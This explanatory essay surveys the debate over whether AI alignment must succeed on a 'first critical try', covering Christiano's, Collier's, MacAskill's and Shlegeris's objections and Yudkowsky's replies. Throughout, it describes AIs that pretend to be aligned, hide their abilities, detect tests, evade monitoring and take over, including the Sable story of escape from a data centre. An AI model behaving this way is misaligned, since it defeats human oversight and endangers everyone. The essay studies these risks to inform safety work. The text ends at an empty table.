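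Several commenters rejected what he said about motives. One wrote that his position is not so obvious that everyone else must be misreading it in haste, and that most of the researchers Habryka quoted clearly understood it, though the description might fit strangers on Twitter. Sam Marks, one of the four researchers, explained that his remark came from private notes from his time as a mathematics graduate student, which makes deliberate misrepresentation unlikely. A long-time admirer of Yudkowsky found phrases such as "disaster monkeys" condescending and thought the essay would put off readers who weren't already convinced.

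Someone else pointed out that critics may be responding to everything Yudkowsky believes, not just to the narrow claim that there is only one try. This is probably the best explanation of the confusion about speed. Yudkowsky does think that a superintelligence could move very fast. In *Irretrievability* he calls this Murphy's Curse of Rapidity and treats it separately from the problem of having only one try. But in 2022 he presented the two ideas side by side, and a critic who rejects the idea about speed may not consider whether there would still be only one try if a superintelligence moved slowly.

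A debate format that one commenter recalled, proposed by the writer David Brin, could test the charge that people cannot repeat the argument back. Each side must first explain the other's argument to the other's satisfaction. Anyone who did this and still disagreed would have understood the claim, whatever their motives.

### Other names for the problem

Yudkowsky proposed the name "Irretrievability Problem" in May 2026 but admitted that he hadn't tried it out on anyone. Unlike "one shot", the name doesn't suggest speed, but it drops the word "first" and so loses the idea that the conditions will be unfamiliar. One commenter thought people should argue for irretrievability and unfamiliarity separately anyway.

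Another commenter preferred "irreversibility", and explained it using Yudkowsky's example of a start-up whose founders can keep trying after a failure but can't recover the money they spent or the reputation they lost. Other suggestions included "one-chance-ness", "make or break" and "Ironman Mode", a setting in some video games that stops players from going back to an earlier save. The commenter who suggested "Ironman Mode" conceded that those players can still start a new game. A commenter who talks to members of parliament and civil servants had done well with "un-unpluggability", which helpfully draws attention to whether LeCun's off switch will still work when people want to use it. Yudkowsky doubted that any name could stop a fool from being a fool, but said he was open to a brief one that "proves empirically to provoke fewer fools".

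One commenter wanted to replace "oneshotness" with the language of control theory, the branch of engineering about keeping systems on course. On this view, people lose control when a system goes off course faster than they can correct it. France in 1940 misjudged both the speed of the German advance and the speed of its own response. This makes speed relevant again, but only relative to the speed of correction. The Mars Observer went wrong slowly, but its controllers had no sensor data showing that anything needed correcting.

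## Does the claim deny that anything can be learned from earlier AI systems?

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky objects to the misreading about speed and also to a second misreading, that people should learn nothing from earlier AIs and "do everything based on theory". He writes in a footnote that he has never said anything like this. He attributes the idea to MIRI's mathematical papers from around 2015, which some people took as an attempt to prove an AI safe in advance. He writes that mathematics can't do that even in principle, and that MIRI knew this from the start.

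Unlike the misreading about speed, this one is easy to find in the work of researchers who know his arguments well.

### Christiano's first disagreement

Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher, published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* in June 2022, partly in response to Yudkowsky's list. His first disagreement is that Yudkowsky "often equivocates" between two claims. Christiano accepts the first, that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but rejects the second, that "you can't learn anything about alignment from experimentation and failures before the critical try".

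The difference matters because, as Christiano says, solving a scientific problem without experiments and failures is incredibly hard. Anyone who accepts the second claim along with the first will be much more pessimistic than the first justifies.

Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot by trial and error. They already have toy models of alignment failures, unanswered theoretical questions, and standards they can't yet meet in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI. They can fail at any of these, notice the failure, and try again without anyone dying.

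Christiano does think alignment lacks a pressure found in most fields, where companies have to fix a product that doesn't work. They can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. Researchers also won't be able to tell from events which of their toy models resembles the real danger. Christiano concludes that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

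Christiano still takes the danger seriously. His post begins with a long list of points he agrees with, including that there is a good chance powerful AIs will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. He also agrees with one of the main reasons for distrusting tests. Developers train an AI by adjusting it to reduce its "loss", a number that measures how far its outputs are from what they want. He accepts that, above some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would keep their loss low in order to preserve their influence over the world. Developers could then learn little about an AI's motives from its low loss.

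Sam Marks made a similar objection in a comment on Christiano's post. He wrote that the "first critical try" framing "downplays the importance of trial-and-error with non-critical tries" (quoted in the discussion of *Irretrievability*). He thought AIs might behave deceptively before they could do it competently, which would give people some chances to catch them and improve their methods. His objection is weaker than Christiano's, because downplaying the importance of earlier tries doesn't amount to denying that people can learn from them.

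### Items 10 and 12 to 14

In item 3 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky grants that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, so that item doesn't contain the claim that Christiano rejects. Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking the information won't be enough come later, mostly in items 10 and 12 to 14.

Item 10 is about training. Developers usually correct an AI by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting the AI to do better. They can't do this with actions that would kill them, so they have to correct the AI while it is too weak to be a threat even if its aims are bad, and hope that the corrections still work when it is strong. A difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use is called a distribution shift, and Yudkowsky thinks this one is big. He expects some version of the problem to affect other ways of building AI too, since nobody would try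 to align a superintelligence while it was running and unaligned.

In item 12, he explains why he expects such a large shift. A more intelligent system has more options in the outside world and probably more ways of thinking. So a problem might first appear at a dangerous level of intelligence, or it might appear early, go away when developers patch it, and return later. The second case would be worse in one respect, because the developers would have counted the patch as a success. The company in the invented example, which retrained its AI until it appeared to stop lying, couldn't tell whether it had removed the tendency to lie or only the lies it could catch.

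Item 13, with its warning about AIs that pretend to be aligned, is also about the order in which problems appear. Suppose that superintelligence brings twenty alignment problems, of which this pretence is one, and that nobody knows when each will first appear. A reasonable guess is that this one comes somewhere in the middle. About ten of the others would then appear only after AIs had started hiding things from their developers. (The number twenty is only for illustration, as Yudkowsky just estimates that around half would come later.)

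Yudkowsky then describes a way around this, which is the best evidence that he thinks researchers can learn from earlier systems. If they can predict a later problem, they can try to produce it early in a weak system and study it. To be safe, they would have to predict all the dangerous problems, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that also worked on the real versions. He thinks this would be hard, but he doesn't call it impossible.

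Item 14 is about a problem that might not appear in early systems. An AI can't seriously consider killing and replacing its makers until it expects to succeed. Researchers can imitate that option in a toy environment and train the AI not to take it. Yudkowsky expects such training to produce only local patches, which would almost certainly break in a superintelligence thinking very different thoughts. He adds that the people running the AI would also be in unfamiliar conditions, where their methods might stop working.

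A commenter on *Irretrievability* explained how this differs from ordinary engineering. The commenter imagined a space capsule whose software had a variable that was always 1 in tests and 0 only when live astronauts were aboard. Many other computations depended on that variable, and nobody could read the code. Engineers would have little reason to trust their tests. A sufficiently intelligent AI might try to work out whether it is being tested, which real rockets don't do.

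The commenter also described a way for an AI to change without deceiving anyone. It might obey its developers in testing because of some combination of beliefs and desires. Later, as one of many copies making discoveries every hour and having intense philosophical conversations, it might change its mind.

These arguments give good reasons to doubt that success with weak AIs will carry over to strong ones, but they don't show how much of it will be lost. Item 12 is about what "may" happen, and the estimate in item 13 is a guess made in ignorance. If deception turned out to be one of the last problems to appear, most of the others would show up while people could still study them.

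### How Christiano answers them

In reply to item 13, Christiano argues that researchers can study deceptive AI in advance, and that the problems deception would hide add less danger than they seem to. If people fail to solve deception, they die regardless of the later problems, and if they solve it, they can see and study those problems too.

This is a good argument because it means people shouldn't count the hidden problems as a separate reason for despair. But it only works if researchers have solved deception and know that they have. It also doesn't address item 14. A perfectly honest AI could report everything it currently wants and still be unable to say what it would do with a chance to take over, if it had never had one and its aims might change before it got one.

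Christiano also denies that there has to be a drastic distribution shift. Developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases, rather than training it at a low level and then using it at a very high one, so no lesson has to carry over very far before they can check and correct it. This is a strong objection to item 12, which is about intelligence, but a weaker one to item 14, because a small increase in intelligence could still be the one that gives an AI a real chance of winning.

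His third answer concerns AIs that hide their abilities while they wait for an opportunity. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which would select against any AI that held back. People should therefore see slightly less impressive achievements before the really dangerous ones. Those achievements would help people judge an AI's capabilities more than its aims, since an AI could do its best work every day and still be waiting for a chance to take over.

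Christiano thinks lessons from earlier systems might carry over a long way. Yudkowsky often compares training an AI to natural selection, which favoured having many descendants but produced humans who don't aim to have as many as possible. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have those qualities across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans ran the breeding carefully, he thinks it would plausibly fail only at a level very far beyond current human abilities.

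So Christiano also expects the method to fail eventually. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how far it would get first, and whether that would be far enough. Christiano doesn't claim to know, and calls his own conclusion from the comparison "much more tentative". He thinks the relevant questions about how AIs generalise are subtle, and that researchers can learn a lot about them in advance. But he thinks researchers mostly don't know the answers yet, and he objects that Yudkowsky writes as if he does know them.

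One possible reply is that experiments are most useful to people who have a theory, because they can use it to predict which results should still hold in new conditions. Without one, researchers may collect many results and not know which to rely on. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Irretrievability* by comparing AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had plenty of observations and recipes that worked but couldn't predict which new recipes would work, or why. Experience can even make things worse. For example, he thinks the French generals of 1940 were confident partly because of what they believed the First World War had taught them.

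This reply implies that experiments are less valuable than Christiano hopes, but experiments are one of the main ways people develop theories. Chemists, for example, learned a great deal from mixing substances, even though alchemists never made an immortality potion.

### Who misrepresented whom?

The argument about equivocation started again in May 2026, this time with Christiano among the accused. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, Oliver Habryka offered four passages, from Christiano, Marks, Carlsmith and a researcher who posts as Buck. He thought all four had attacked a weaker position than the one Yudkowsky holds, although he said some of them had made valid points while doing so.

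Habryka quoted Carlsmith as writing that in AI alignment "you do still get to learn from non-existential failures", and that people might catch AIs trying to take over. Yudkowsky could accept both statements.

A commenter called Ryan was surprised by the accusation. As he understood them, the four researchers accept that there is a first critical try and think people can learn from earlier experiments. He didn't see how the essay argued against that. He thought the real disagreement had to be about how much of the learning would carry over, and he found nothing in the essay to help work that out.

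Someone replied that Christiano had replaced the word "enough" with "anything". Suppose Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, and Bob complains that she is downplaying how selling paintings lets them pay rent. Alice already knows that paintings bring in money, so Bob hasn't answered her question. On this view, Yudkowsky has always been asking whether people can learn enough from earlier AI systems.

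Ryan then agreed that Christiano's and Marks's descriptions didn't fit the 2026 essay, but Christiano and Marks had written them four years earlier, about the 2022 list. Ryan thought the list mostly kept the two claims separate and that Marks's description of it was fair. He also remembered Yudkowsky often blurring the first claim with a milder version of the second, which is that it's very hard to learn much beforehand.

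A defender of the essay objected to Marks's word "downplays," pointing out that NASA's job doesn't get easier if it can't run experiments. Having only one launch means that tests aren't sufficient, but if anything, it is a reason to care more about them. That is true of the idea of a first critical try, but Marks was commenting on how Yudkowsky presents it. An author who believes that practice is essential can still spend most of his time explaining why it won't work.

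Another commenter checked the four quotations against the list and rated how much of a straw man each was. Item 3 allows for gathering information, but the commenter noted that it doesn't promise the information will reveal anything about aligning a lethally dangerous AI, and described the later items on that question as "extremely negative". The commenter therefore considered "you can't learn anything" only a mild exaggeration of those items, and rated Christiano's sentence 25 percent straw man. The other three got 0 percent, Marks because he had summarised the list accurately, and Carlsmith and Buck because they hadn't claimed to summarise it. The commenter also thought Yudkowsky should forgive a little exaggeration in the replies, since he had introduced the list himself as a "poorly organized list of individual rants".

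The ratings seem about right. Christiano's "anything" is wrong about the list, because item 13 describes how people might study later problems early. But someone who reads so many discouraging items in a row could easily get the impression he describes. Habryka's case against the others is weaker. He admitted that he hadn't reread Carlsmith's essays before including him and might have mischaracterised them, and the commenter who told the story about Alice and Bob didn't think Buck had misrepresented anything.

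It is harder to judge whether Yudkowsky "often" equivocates, since that depends on years of essays and conversations. Ryan thought it was unclear. Another commenter asked for examples and suggested that the essay would at least be useful in future, because people could send Yudkowsky a link to it if he ever claimed that nothing can be learned from experiments before the critical try.

### Learning something and learning enough

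A commenter who had discussed the dispute with Habryka pointed out that someone can believe experiments on weaker AIs are incredibly valuable and also believe that, on the present course, people won't get enough of them, or good enough ones, to solve alignment. The commenter was sure that Yudkowsky believes both.

Suppose that a critical try with no preparation would have a 95 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that years of work on weaker AIs would lower it to 60 percent. That work might be the most valuable research ever done, because it would make survival eight times as likely, but humanity would still probably not survive. People would emphasise the improvement if they wanted to defend the research, or the remaining risk if they wanted to stop the project.

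Marks's current view, given in the same discussion, is that there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and he accepts that this means there will be critical tries. But he thinks the probability depends importantly on what people do beforehand with less capable AIs. They can use these AIs for research on alignment and on controlling AIs that might be misaligned, make the world harder to attack, and get the AIs to do useful work, including alignment research. By "importantly" he means that a forecast of catastrophe would be substantially less accurate if it left this work out, and he expects people can in practice change the overall probability substantially.

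In his view, how much they can change it depends on how long they have with the weaker AIs, how well they choose and carry out the work, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones in the ways that matter. He thinks Yudkowsky often explains how such preparation could fail but seldom engages with the best reasons for expecting it to help. An essay showing that people can prepare for a critical try and still fail doesn't change his mind, because he already agreed with that.

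Yudkowsky's main answer, already given in the essay, is the argument's fourth premise, about the difference in conditions. He writes that "there just isn't a nonlethal way to test out lethal levels of superintelligence". This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle whether Marks's third condition is met. No test can be identical to the critical try, but one could still be similar in the ways that matter, just as engineers can learn something about a crash with a person from a crash test with a dummy.

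Buck had argued that the critical try might not differ from earlier ones in the relevant respects. One commenter thought the remaining disagreement was that people on Yudkowsky's side expect a single important difference to be fatal, while Buck must think either that it would take more than one or that each possible difference is much less likely than they believe.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there are twenty ways in which the critical try might differ dangerously from everything before it, each with an independent 5 percent chance of occurring. The chance of at least one dangerous difference is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If each has only a 1 percent chance, that falls to about 18 percent. If each has a 5 percent chance but a catastrophe requires at least three of them, the chance of catastrophe is about 8 percent. In all three cases there is a first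 critical try, and people have learned a great deal from earlier systems.

Nobody knows the real numbers, so people rely on general expectations. One commenter drew on the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, to argue that nothing is truly unique and that people can usually learn from similar cases. On this view, anyone who claims that one future step will be crucially different from all the earlier ones needs to argue for it. The commenter also said that if safety researchers at the leading AI companies thought they could learn a great deal from one model to the next, that would be important evidence.

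Items 10 to 14 are an attempt at that argument, and they identify a particular difference: an AI would have a real chance to take over for the first time. That seems enough to justify serious worry about the step, but it doesn't show that preparation will fail, because an AI with decent aims would also get that chance and not take it.

### Finding misalignment and fixing it

Ryan gave a more specific reason for hope. If a type of misalignment emerges early, people can study it while AIs are weak, although he accepted that what they learn might not transfer to stronger ones. If it emerges late, they can first get a lot of useful work out of the earlier AIs, and might even be able to hand the alignment problem over to them.

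The difficult case is misalignment that emerges early but stays hidden until late. People couldn't study it because they wouldn't know it was there, and they couldn't safely rely on the earlier AIs because those AIs would have it too. Marks pointed out in 2022 that if AIs try to deceive people before they are good at it, some of this misalignment will come to light in time. But catching these attempts doesn't guarantee that developers will fix the cause, and careless retraining might only leave them with the AIs that are better at hiding their misalignment.

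Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a strategy for aligning an early AGI even if the first attempt goes wrong. The strategy relies on several different kinds of checks to reveal misalignment so that developers can correct it. The checks are named after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters.

Item 3 doesn't rule this out. If the checks catch a misaligned AI before it can defeat humanity, the failure is non-critical and the developers can try again. If they don't catch it by then, the checks become part of the critical try and have to work the first time. The strategy depends on how early the checks work and whether several of them could fail for the same reason. For example, an AI that could tell when it was being tested might pass every check that relies on observing its behaviour.

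That is one reason for the interest in interpretability, which might reveal an AI's aims without relying on how it chooses to behave. The commenter who imagined the space capsule puts much of their remaining hope in interpretability, because it can catch a problem in time and so turn a critical failure into a regular one. They also suggested making the critical try more like earlier ones, by running huge, realistic tests and using techniques that stop an AI from recognising them as tests.

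Someone else asked what this would change in the long run, since the company would fix the problem it had found and keep going so that OpenAI didn't catch up, and then everyone would die a little later. The first commenter had already described something similar from several war games at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Slightly superhuman AIs warned their company's chief executive that they couldn't reliably align the next generation and needed more time, but the chief executives, worried about competitors, overruled them.

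A war game is weak evidence of what a real executive would do, but it illustrates the institutional problem that Christiano described in 2022. Even if researchers learn the necessary lessons from a weaker AI, the company still has to wait while they apply those lessons.

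## Does gradual progress give more than one chance?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future at the point where an AI becomes able to kill everyone. People can correct an AI that goes wrong only before that point, while they are still stronger than it. They call the gap between before and after "the greatest and most central difficulty" in aligning a superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak picked out that line when he criticised the book. He thought they were assuming a sharp threshold between AIs that are superintelligent and AIs that aren't. His remarks appear in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a LessWrong post by someone who had noticed several reviewers making the same complaint.

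AI could go from being unable to overpower humanity to being able to without crossing a sharp threshold. Similarly, a girl who grows a little stronger every month will eventually be able to beat her father at arm-wrestling, even if nobody can name the day this became possible. It is harder to say whether such gradual progress would give people more than one chance.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* summarises the book's story about how disaster might happen. Engineers at a company called Galvanic leave an AI named Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable works out how to get around its training and escape from its data centre, then takes over the world within months.

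### Collier's inference and Harms's reply

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review in the magazine Asterisk, quotes the book's line that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Collier worries about superintelligence herself, but she thinks this line depends on a fast takeoff. If AI jumps from subhuman to superhuman, people can't learn much from the systems they have now. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she writes, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal".

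She complains that the authors give fast takeoff two sentences in their introduction and never defend it. She also points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from village-idiot to Einstein-level intelligence in almost no time, but it has now spent quite a while in between. This is a fair criticism of his predictions about how fast AI would progress.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title). He compares superintelligence to an asteroid spotted so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Space agencies can draw on what they learned from flying many earlier spacecraft, but they can't try again after a miss, because it would kill everyone.

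Harms was puzzled by Collier's inference and guessed that she might have had in mind something like a role-playing game, in which a player fights weak enemies until she is skilled enough for the final boss. He thinks there is some truth in this and agrees that going slowly helps. But losing to a weak enemy and learning from it isn't an attempt to beat the boss. In his words, people get "some opportunity to learn from failures on related goals that are likely easier".

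They are partly arguing about the word "shot". Collier seems to count every attempt to align a capable AI, while Harms counts only attempts with an AI that could take over. His count is the one that matches the first-critical-try claim, and on that count her inference fails, because approaching a threshold slowly doesn't allow anyone to go back and cross it again. (Whether people might face several critical tries in succession is a different question.)

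Collier had also written that the authors assume existing AIs are so unlike what lies beyond a foom that "any work we do now is irrelevant". Harms answered that the work is insufficient rather than irrelevant. Collier has since removed the foom from the sentence, which now says the authors assume that studying today's AIs "can't teach us anything". The revision improves the point about speed, but Christiano's critics objected to the same word, "anything".

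### How long is the "before"?

Collier replied to Harms in the comments. She accepted that her language about foom had been too extreme, but maintained that the book's case needs a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and the ones before it. She suspected that their main disagreement was over whether gradual progress gives more than one chance, and she now had a better argument than the one in her review.

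Harms had defined the "it" of the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. She replied that such a system could take over by definition, but that this was no reason to assume every misaligned superintelligence could. She argued that taking over is hard in ways that intelligence might not overcome. The biologists she had consulted were very sceptical that an AI could do the bioengineering in these stories without many rounds of slow physical experiments. She therefore expects a huge range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but still can't overthrow humanity on their own. What happens in that range would depend a lot on how people respond.

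If Collier is right, people could face a misaligned superintelligence, suffer a terrible failure and survive to study it. That wouldn't give them a second critical try, but it would improve their odds of succeeding on the first, because their last test beforehand would be much more like the critical try than any test available today. However, the AI they were testing would be cleverer than they are and might know that it was being tested.

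She also said that she objected mainly to the authors' certainty, and would have agreed with a book arguing that there is an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying. She claimed only that there is a strong case that gradual progress might save people, and that the authors hadn't dealt with that case properly. In a reply that appears to be from Harms, the writer agreed that the book doesn't prove that death is certain, but suggested that she was holding an ordinary argument to the standard of an irrefutable proof. Her standard was not unreasonable, given the book's title.

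### Sable's night

As evidence for a hidden discontinuity, Collier cited Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, which she described as waking up overnight with a completely new ability and desire to escape. Other commenters thought she had misread the story. Sable's engineers had made three technical advances, which one commenter compared to the differences between real generations of AI models. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that AIs had been thinking about how to avoid retraining as far back as 2024. The engineers also built in Sable's wordless way of reasoning, which Collier had claimed Sable invented.

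Someone else noticed that a corrected version of her point still holds. During the night, Sable's thoughts change into a form the company's monitoring tools can't read, and the same change makes it more capable. In a story with more gradual progress, the two might not have happened at once.

According to Harms, the authors chose an AI that can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity, to show that their argument doesn't need a foom. Alexander recommends the book, but he still thought that they imagine an AI going "from zero to scary too fast for anyone to notice", and he couldn't explain why they think so. Even if the argument works at any speed, a story in which everything is decided in one night was a poor way to show that, especially to readers who remembered the 2008 foom debate.

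One suggestion in the comments on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* is that the discontinuity comes from the AI's opportunities rather than from a sudden leap in intelligence. Its abilities might grow smoothly, and several versions might have been scheming for a long time. The earlier alignment work gets its first real test when the company runs a version that can win.

Another commenter mentioned the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after seals in a booster got too cold before launch. A seal can cool one degree at a time, but it either holds in the hot gas or lets it out. The person who had asked the question replied that AI "might" fail like this, but the book's conclusion requires such a failure to be almost certain. That is a good reply to the book's title, but it doesn't affect the first-critical-try claim, which doesn't include a probability.

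### The same threshold in two weeks and in three years

Suppose that on 1 January a company's best model can do most of an AI researcher's work but could not defeat humanity, and that a later model could. The company starts running the later model on 15 January on a fast schedule, or three years after the first model on a slow one. Both schedules have the same danger threshold and only one critical try.

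The two schedules allow very different amounts of preparation. Suppose a round of safety work takes ten days, in which researchers design a test, run it, argue about the result and retrain the model. The fast schedule has room for one complete round and the slow schedule for 109. Suppose also that the company's methods have six flaws, any of which would be fatal in the later model, and that each round has a 2 percent chance of exposing any particular flaw, which the researchers then fix for good. If the flaws are exposed independently, the chance of having fixed all six is less than one in ten billion after one round and (1 − 0.98^109)^6, or about 50 percent, after 109.

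A slower schedule also leaves more time to act on bad news. If the first round exposes a flaw that nobody knows how to fix, researchers on the fast schedule have four days to persuade their managers, their rivals and perhaps a government to stop. On the slow schedule they have almost three years, which is long enough to pass a law.

If there is also a seventh flaw that appears only in an AI with a real chance of taking over, no round on either schedule will expose it. People will then survive only if their fixes for the other six happen to fix this one too, or if they have a theory good enough to predict it.

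Speed is therefore not part of what "first critical try" means, but it can make an enormous difference to the try's chance of success. Defenders of the claim tend to talk about the seventh flaw, while critics tend to talk about the 109 rounds. Harms is a partial exception, because he grants that long exposure to weaker AIs would help.

Collier argued from continuous progress, which isn't quite the same as slow progress. A company might produce a slightly better model every hour, in which case progress would be smooth but nobody would have time to study any of the models. Or it might keep one model for three years and then install one huge upgrade, in which case researchers would have plenty of time to study a model, but it would be unlike the one that mattered. Harms points out that *AI 2027* reached an intelligence explosion by extrapolating trends its forecasters considered predictable.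 Gradual progress helps most when the steps are small and people have time to examine each one.

### MacAskill's chain of helpers

*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a long passage from the philosopher William MacAskill's review of the book, in which he argues for the 109 rounds. He thinks sudden, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely. AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years, which is quick but much slower than the "days or seconds" Yudkowsky once considered.

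MacAskill's main complaint is that the argument leaves out the months or years before the first superintelligences. During that time people could put vast numbers of AIs to work on alignment, and they would also learn much more about what the first superintelligences will be like. He asks whether humans can align something slightly weaker than AGI, whether they and that system can then align AGI, whether all of them can align the next system, and so on, rather than whether humans can align a strong superintelligence. He calls it "misguided" to think that a gradual ramp has little value because the first critical try still comes at the end of it.

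His chain could help even on the fast schedule. If AIs did the safety work, a round might take an hour instead of ten days, and more than three hundred rounds would fit in two weeks. But the first helpers have to be trustworthy, because a misaligned AI that hides its aims would be a bad choice to check its successor. MIRI says in *The Problem* that plans to align a superintelligence with the help of unaligned AIs are unsound.

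*The Problem*'s main author, Rob Bensinger, told MacAskill much what Harms had told Collier, that MIRI considers current work insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that it is insufficient, given the help that near-AGI systems might provide and the extra time that people might gain by keeping misaligned ones under control. He suggested that the risk of an AI takeover might be anywhere from 1 to 40 percent, and that the right response is to try many measures that each help a bit. A commenter asked in return how anyone could be confident that such measures would be sufficient.

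MacAskill doesn't need that confidence, because a 40 percent risk allows for a great deal of failure. MIRI's estimate of more than 90 percent leaves much less room for success. For it to be right, either the risk must stay that high even if the world gets a fairly long and well-used period with AIs near human level, or such a period must be very unlikely.

### A three-year window

MIRI does think such a period is unlikely. In *The Problem*, it observes that the best Go programs improved in about a year from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best. It expects something similar in other skills, and writes that people will have to solve many alignment problems on the first critical try, "with little time to iterate and no prior experience" of solving them on weaker systems.

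According to that sentence, there would still be a first critical try on the slow schedule, but researchers would have time to iterate and might also have experience with weaker systems. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who posts as Buck, objected to the sentence in the discussion under the essay. He thought it didn't hold for a slow takeoff and that MIRI was assuming a fast one without saying so.

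Harms asked whether a three-year window with near-human AGIs, before anything was obviously superintelligent, would change the conclusion. Shlegeris thought it would change a lot. People would see that AI was very important, they could study how misaligned behaviour arises and test remedies, and they could use the AIs for research and for protection against stronger ones. He said such a window would make the analysis far more complicated, and that after doing it he considered a takeover about three times less likely. His overall estimate of the chance of a takeover was around 35 percent.

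Harms agreed that such work would have a better chance if progress was gradual. He was more pessimistic about people making the necessary scientific breakthroughs in the window, and wasn't sure this disagreement mattered. One of the essay's editors went further and thought the optimists were too confident about what the window would look like. The editor thought their hopes for it, such as AIs that solve alignment or a breakthrough in interpretability, were likely to fail together. The editor also saw little point in explaining the difference between fast and gradual progress in a short introduction if MIRI expected the same result from both.

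Shlegeris answered with an analogy to someone who fears an invasion of the United States, doesn't know which coast the enemy would land on, and recommends a bigger army in either case. That person would still be wrong to announce a landing on the east coast, because other people need an accurate description to judge the argument. He is right, because a reader who sees only the fast version can't tell whether MIRI has an answer to the slow one.

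### Dragons

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky answered the slow version with an analogy in which a city is raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. The citizens can learn a lot from the dragon while it is small, but what they learn has to work on the adult the first time. He argues that even if the dragon takes a decade to mature instead of a day, or a hundred dragons grow at different rates, the citizens still have to get from the time when no dragon can destroy the city to the time when one can, without making a fatal mistake.

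Shlegeris accepted that nobody can avoid all risk in that step. But Yudkowsky was claiming that the lessons would probably fail, which the dragons don't show. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, although Australia is a different place. The dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* presents the dispute through two invented characters. Doomimir insists that the problem is fatal "whether it takes a day or a decade". Simplicia agrees that the risk is real and asks why he is so sure it is high.

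Yudkowsky had given a hypothetical example of why gradual progress might not be enough. In it, two dozen things change between the stage when people can survive their failures and the stage when they can't. Researchers notice earlier signs of twelve of these changes. They anticipate another six and deliberately produce them in the laboratory. The last six surprise them, and a third of their solutions fail as a result, which he concluded would be fatal.

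A commenter replied that two-thirds of the solutions might be enough if they overlapped, since a single working monitor could catch a malicious AI. Simplicia objects instead that anyone can make success look unlikely by dividing it into enough pieces. Even if the true chance of success were 90 percent, each of 24 independent pieces would need a chance of about 99.6 percent, which few people would dare to claim. Someone could have argued in the same way that programs would never draw pictures people like, because they would have to get hands, birds and colours right. But those problems turned out not to be independent, and programs now draw such pictures.

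Simplicia's objection counts against the number 24 but doesn't rule out surprises. Another comment is more relevant to the question of speed. The commenter could see why many things would change at once if AI improved very fast in calendar time, but expected them to change mostly one at a time in a gradual takeoff, so that researchers could deal with each change before the next. Yudkowsky doubted that the changes would be spaced out like this. His examples included AIs becoming smarter than any individual human and AIs writing their own successors.

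Shlegeris argued that an AI becomes dangerous when it both wants to take over and is able to, and he sees no strong reason for both to happen at similar levels of ability. If an AI wants to take over before it can, people can study that desire while the AI is weak. How long they have depends on how fast AI progresses. If the January model's successors started plotting four-fifths of the way to the danger threshold, researchers would have about seven months on the slow schedule and less than three days on the fast one.

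Seven months help only if people notice the plotting, so Yudkowsky cares more about what researchers have anticipated than about what they could have discovered earlier by looking harder. "Death requires only that we do not infer one key truth," he wrote. Shlegeris replied that he was discussing gradual progress because Yudkowsky had claimed the problem would be just as bad in that case. He complained that people on the other side kept switching between saying something was true and saying it would be true even if AI improved gradually.

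Even MIRI wants more time. It writes in *The Problem* that a survivable path probably requires delaying superintelligence for a long time, and that aligning it could take several generations of researchers. Yudkowsky doubts that two more years would be enough for a company like Anthropic, but he allowed that if a couple of years of testing could produce a solution, the world might be able to secure that time with less sacrifice than a worldwide shutdown would require. Shlegeris expects real AI companies to be far more reckless than the careful developers in his argument. The slow schedule leaves room for 109 rounds of safety work, but a company in a hurry might do five.

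## How many critical tries could there be?

The fast and slow schedules each had one critical try because the example stopped at the first model that could defeat humanity. A real company would probably go on to build another. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith points out that people could get the first critical try right and then build an even more powerful AI that could also take over. To prevent a particular failure from ever happening, they have to avoid it on every try.

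The number of critical tries depends partly on what counts as one. Under Carlsmith's broadest definition, people make a critical try with respect to an assumption whenever they act on it and being wrong would lead to a failure they consider critical. The sip of bottled water is one example. People make such tries all the time, so a large number of them isn't alarming unless each has a real chance of failing.

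Carlsmith also imagines scientists who want to do an experiment near a supervolcano and think there is a 10 percent chance that it will set off an eruption and kill everyone. They shouldn't go ahead, but they wouldn't necessarily need any special skill to survive if they did, because the volcano may be stable whatever they do. Some tries with AI might be like this. A company might not know whether its AI is scheming, which means pretending to be aligned in order to get power later. The company could still survive without having learned how to prevent scheming, if its training method happens not to produce any.

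A company can also make a critical try without meaning to rely on an AI's aims. Carlsmith expects that people will often argue, especially in the near term, that an AI system is safe because it couldn't do some dangerous thing even if it tried. If people rely on that to avoid a catastrophe, they are making a critical try with respect to the AI's capabilities.

### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

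A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is the ability to disempower all of humanity. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of DSA, and each has its own first critical try. The examples in the table are his or close to his.

| Kind of DSA | Example | What would lead to disaster | Can people avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
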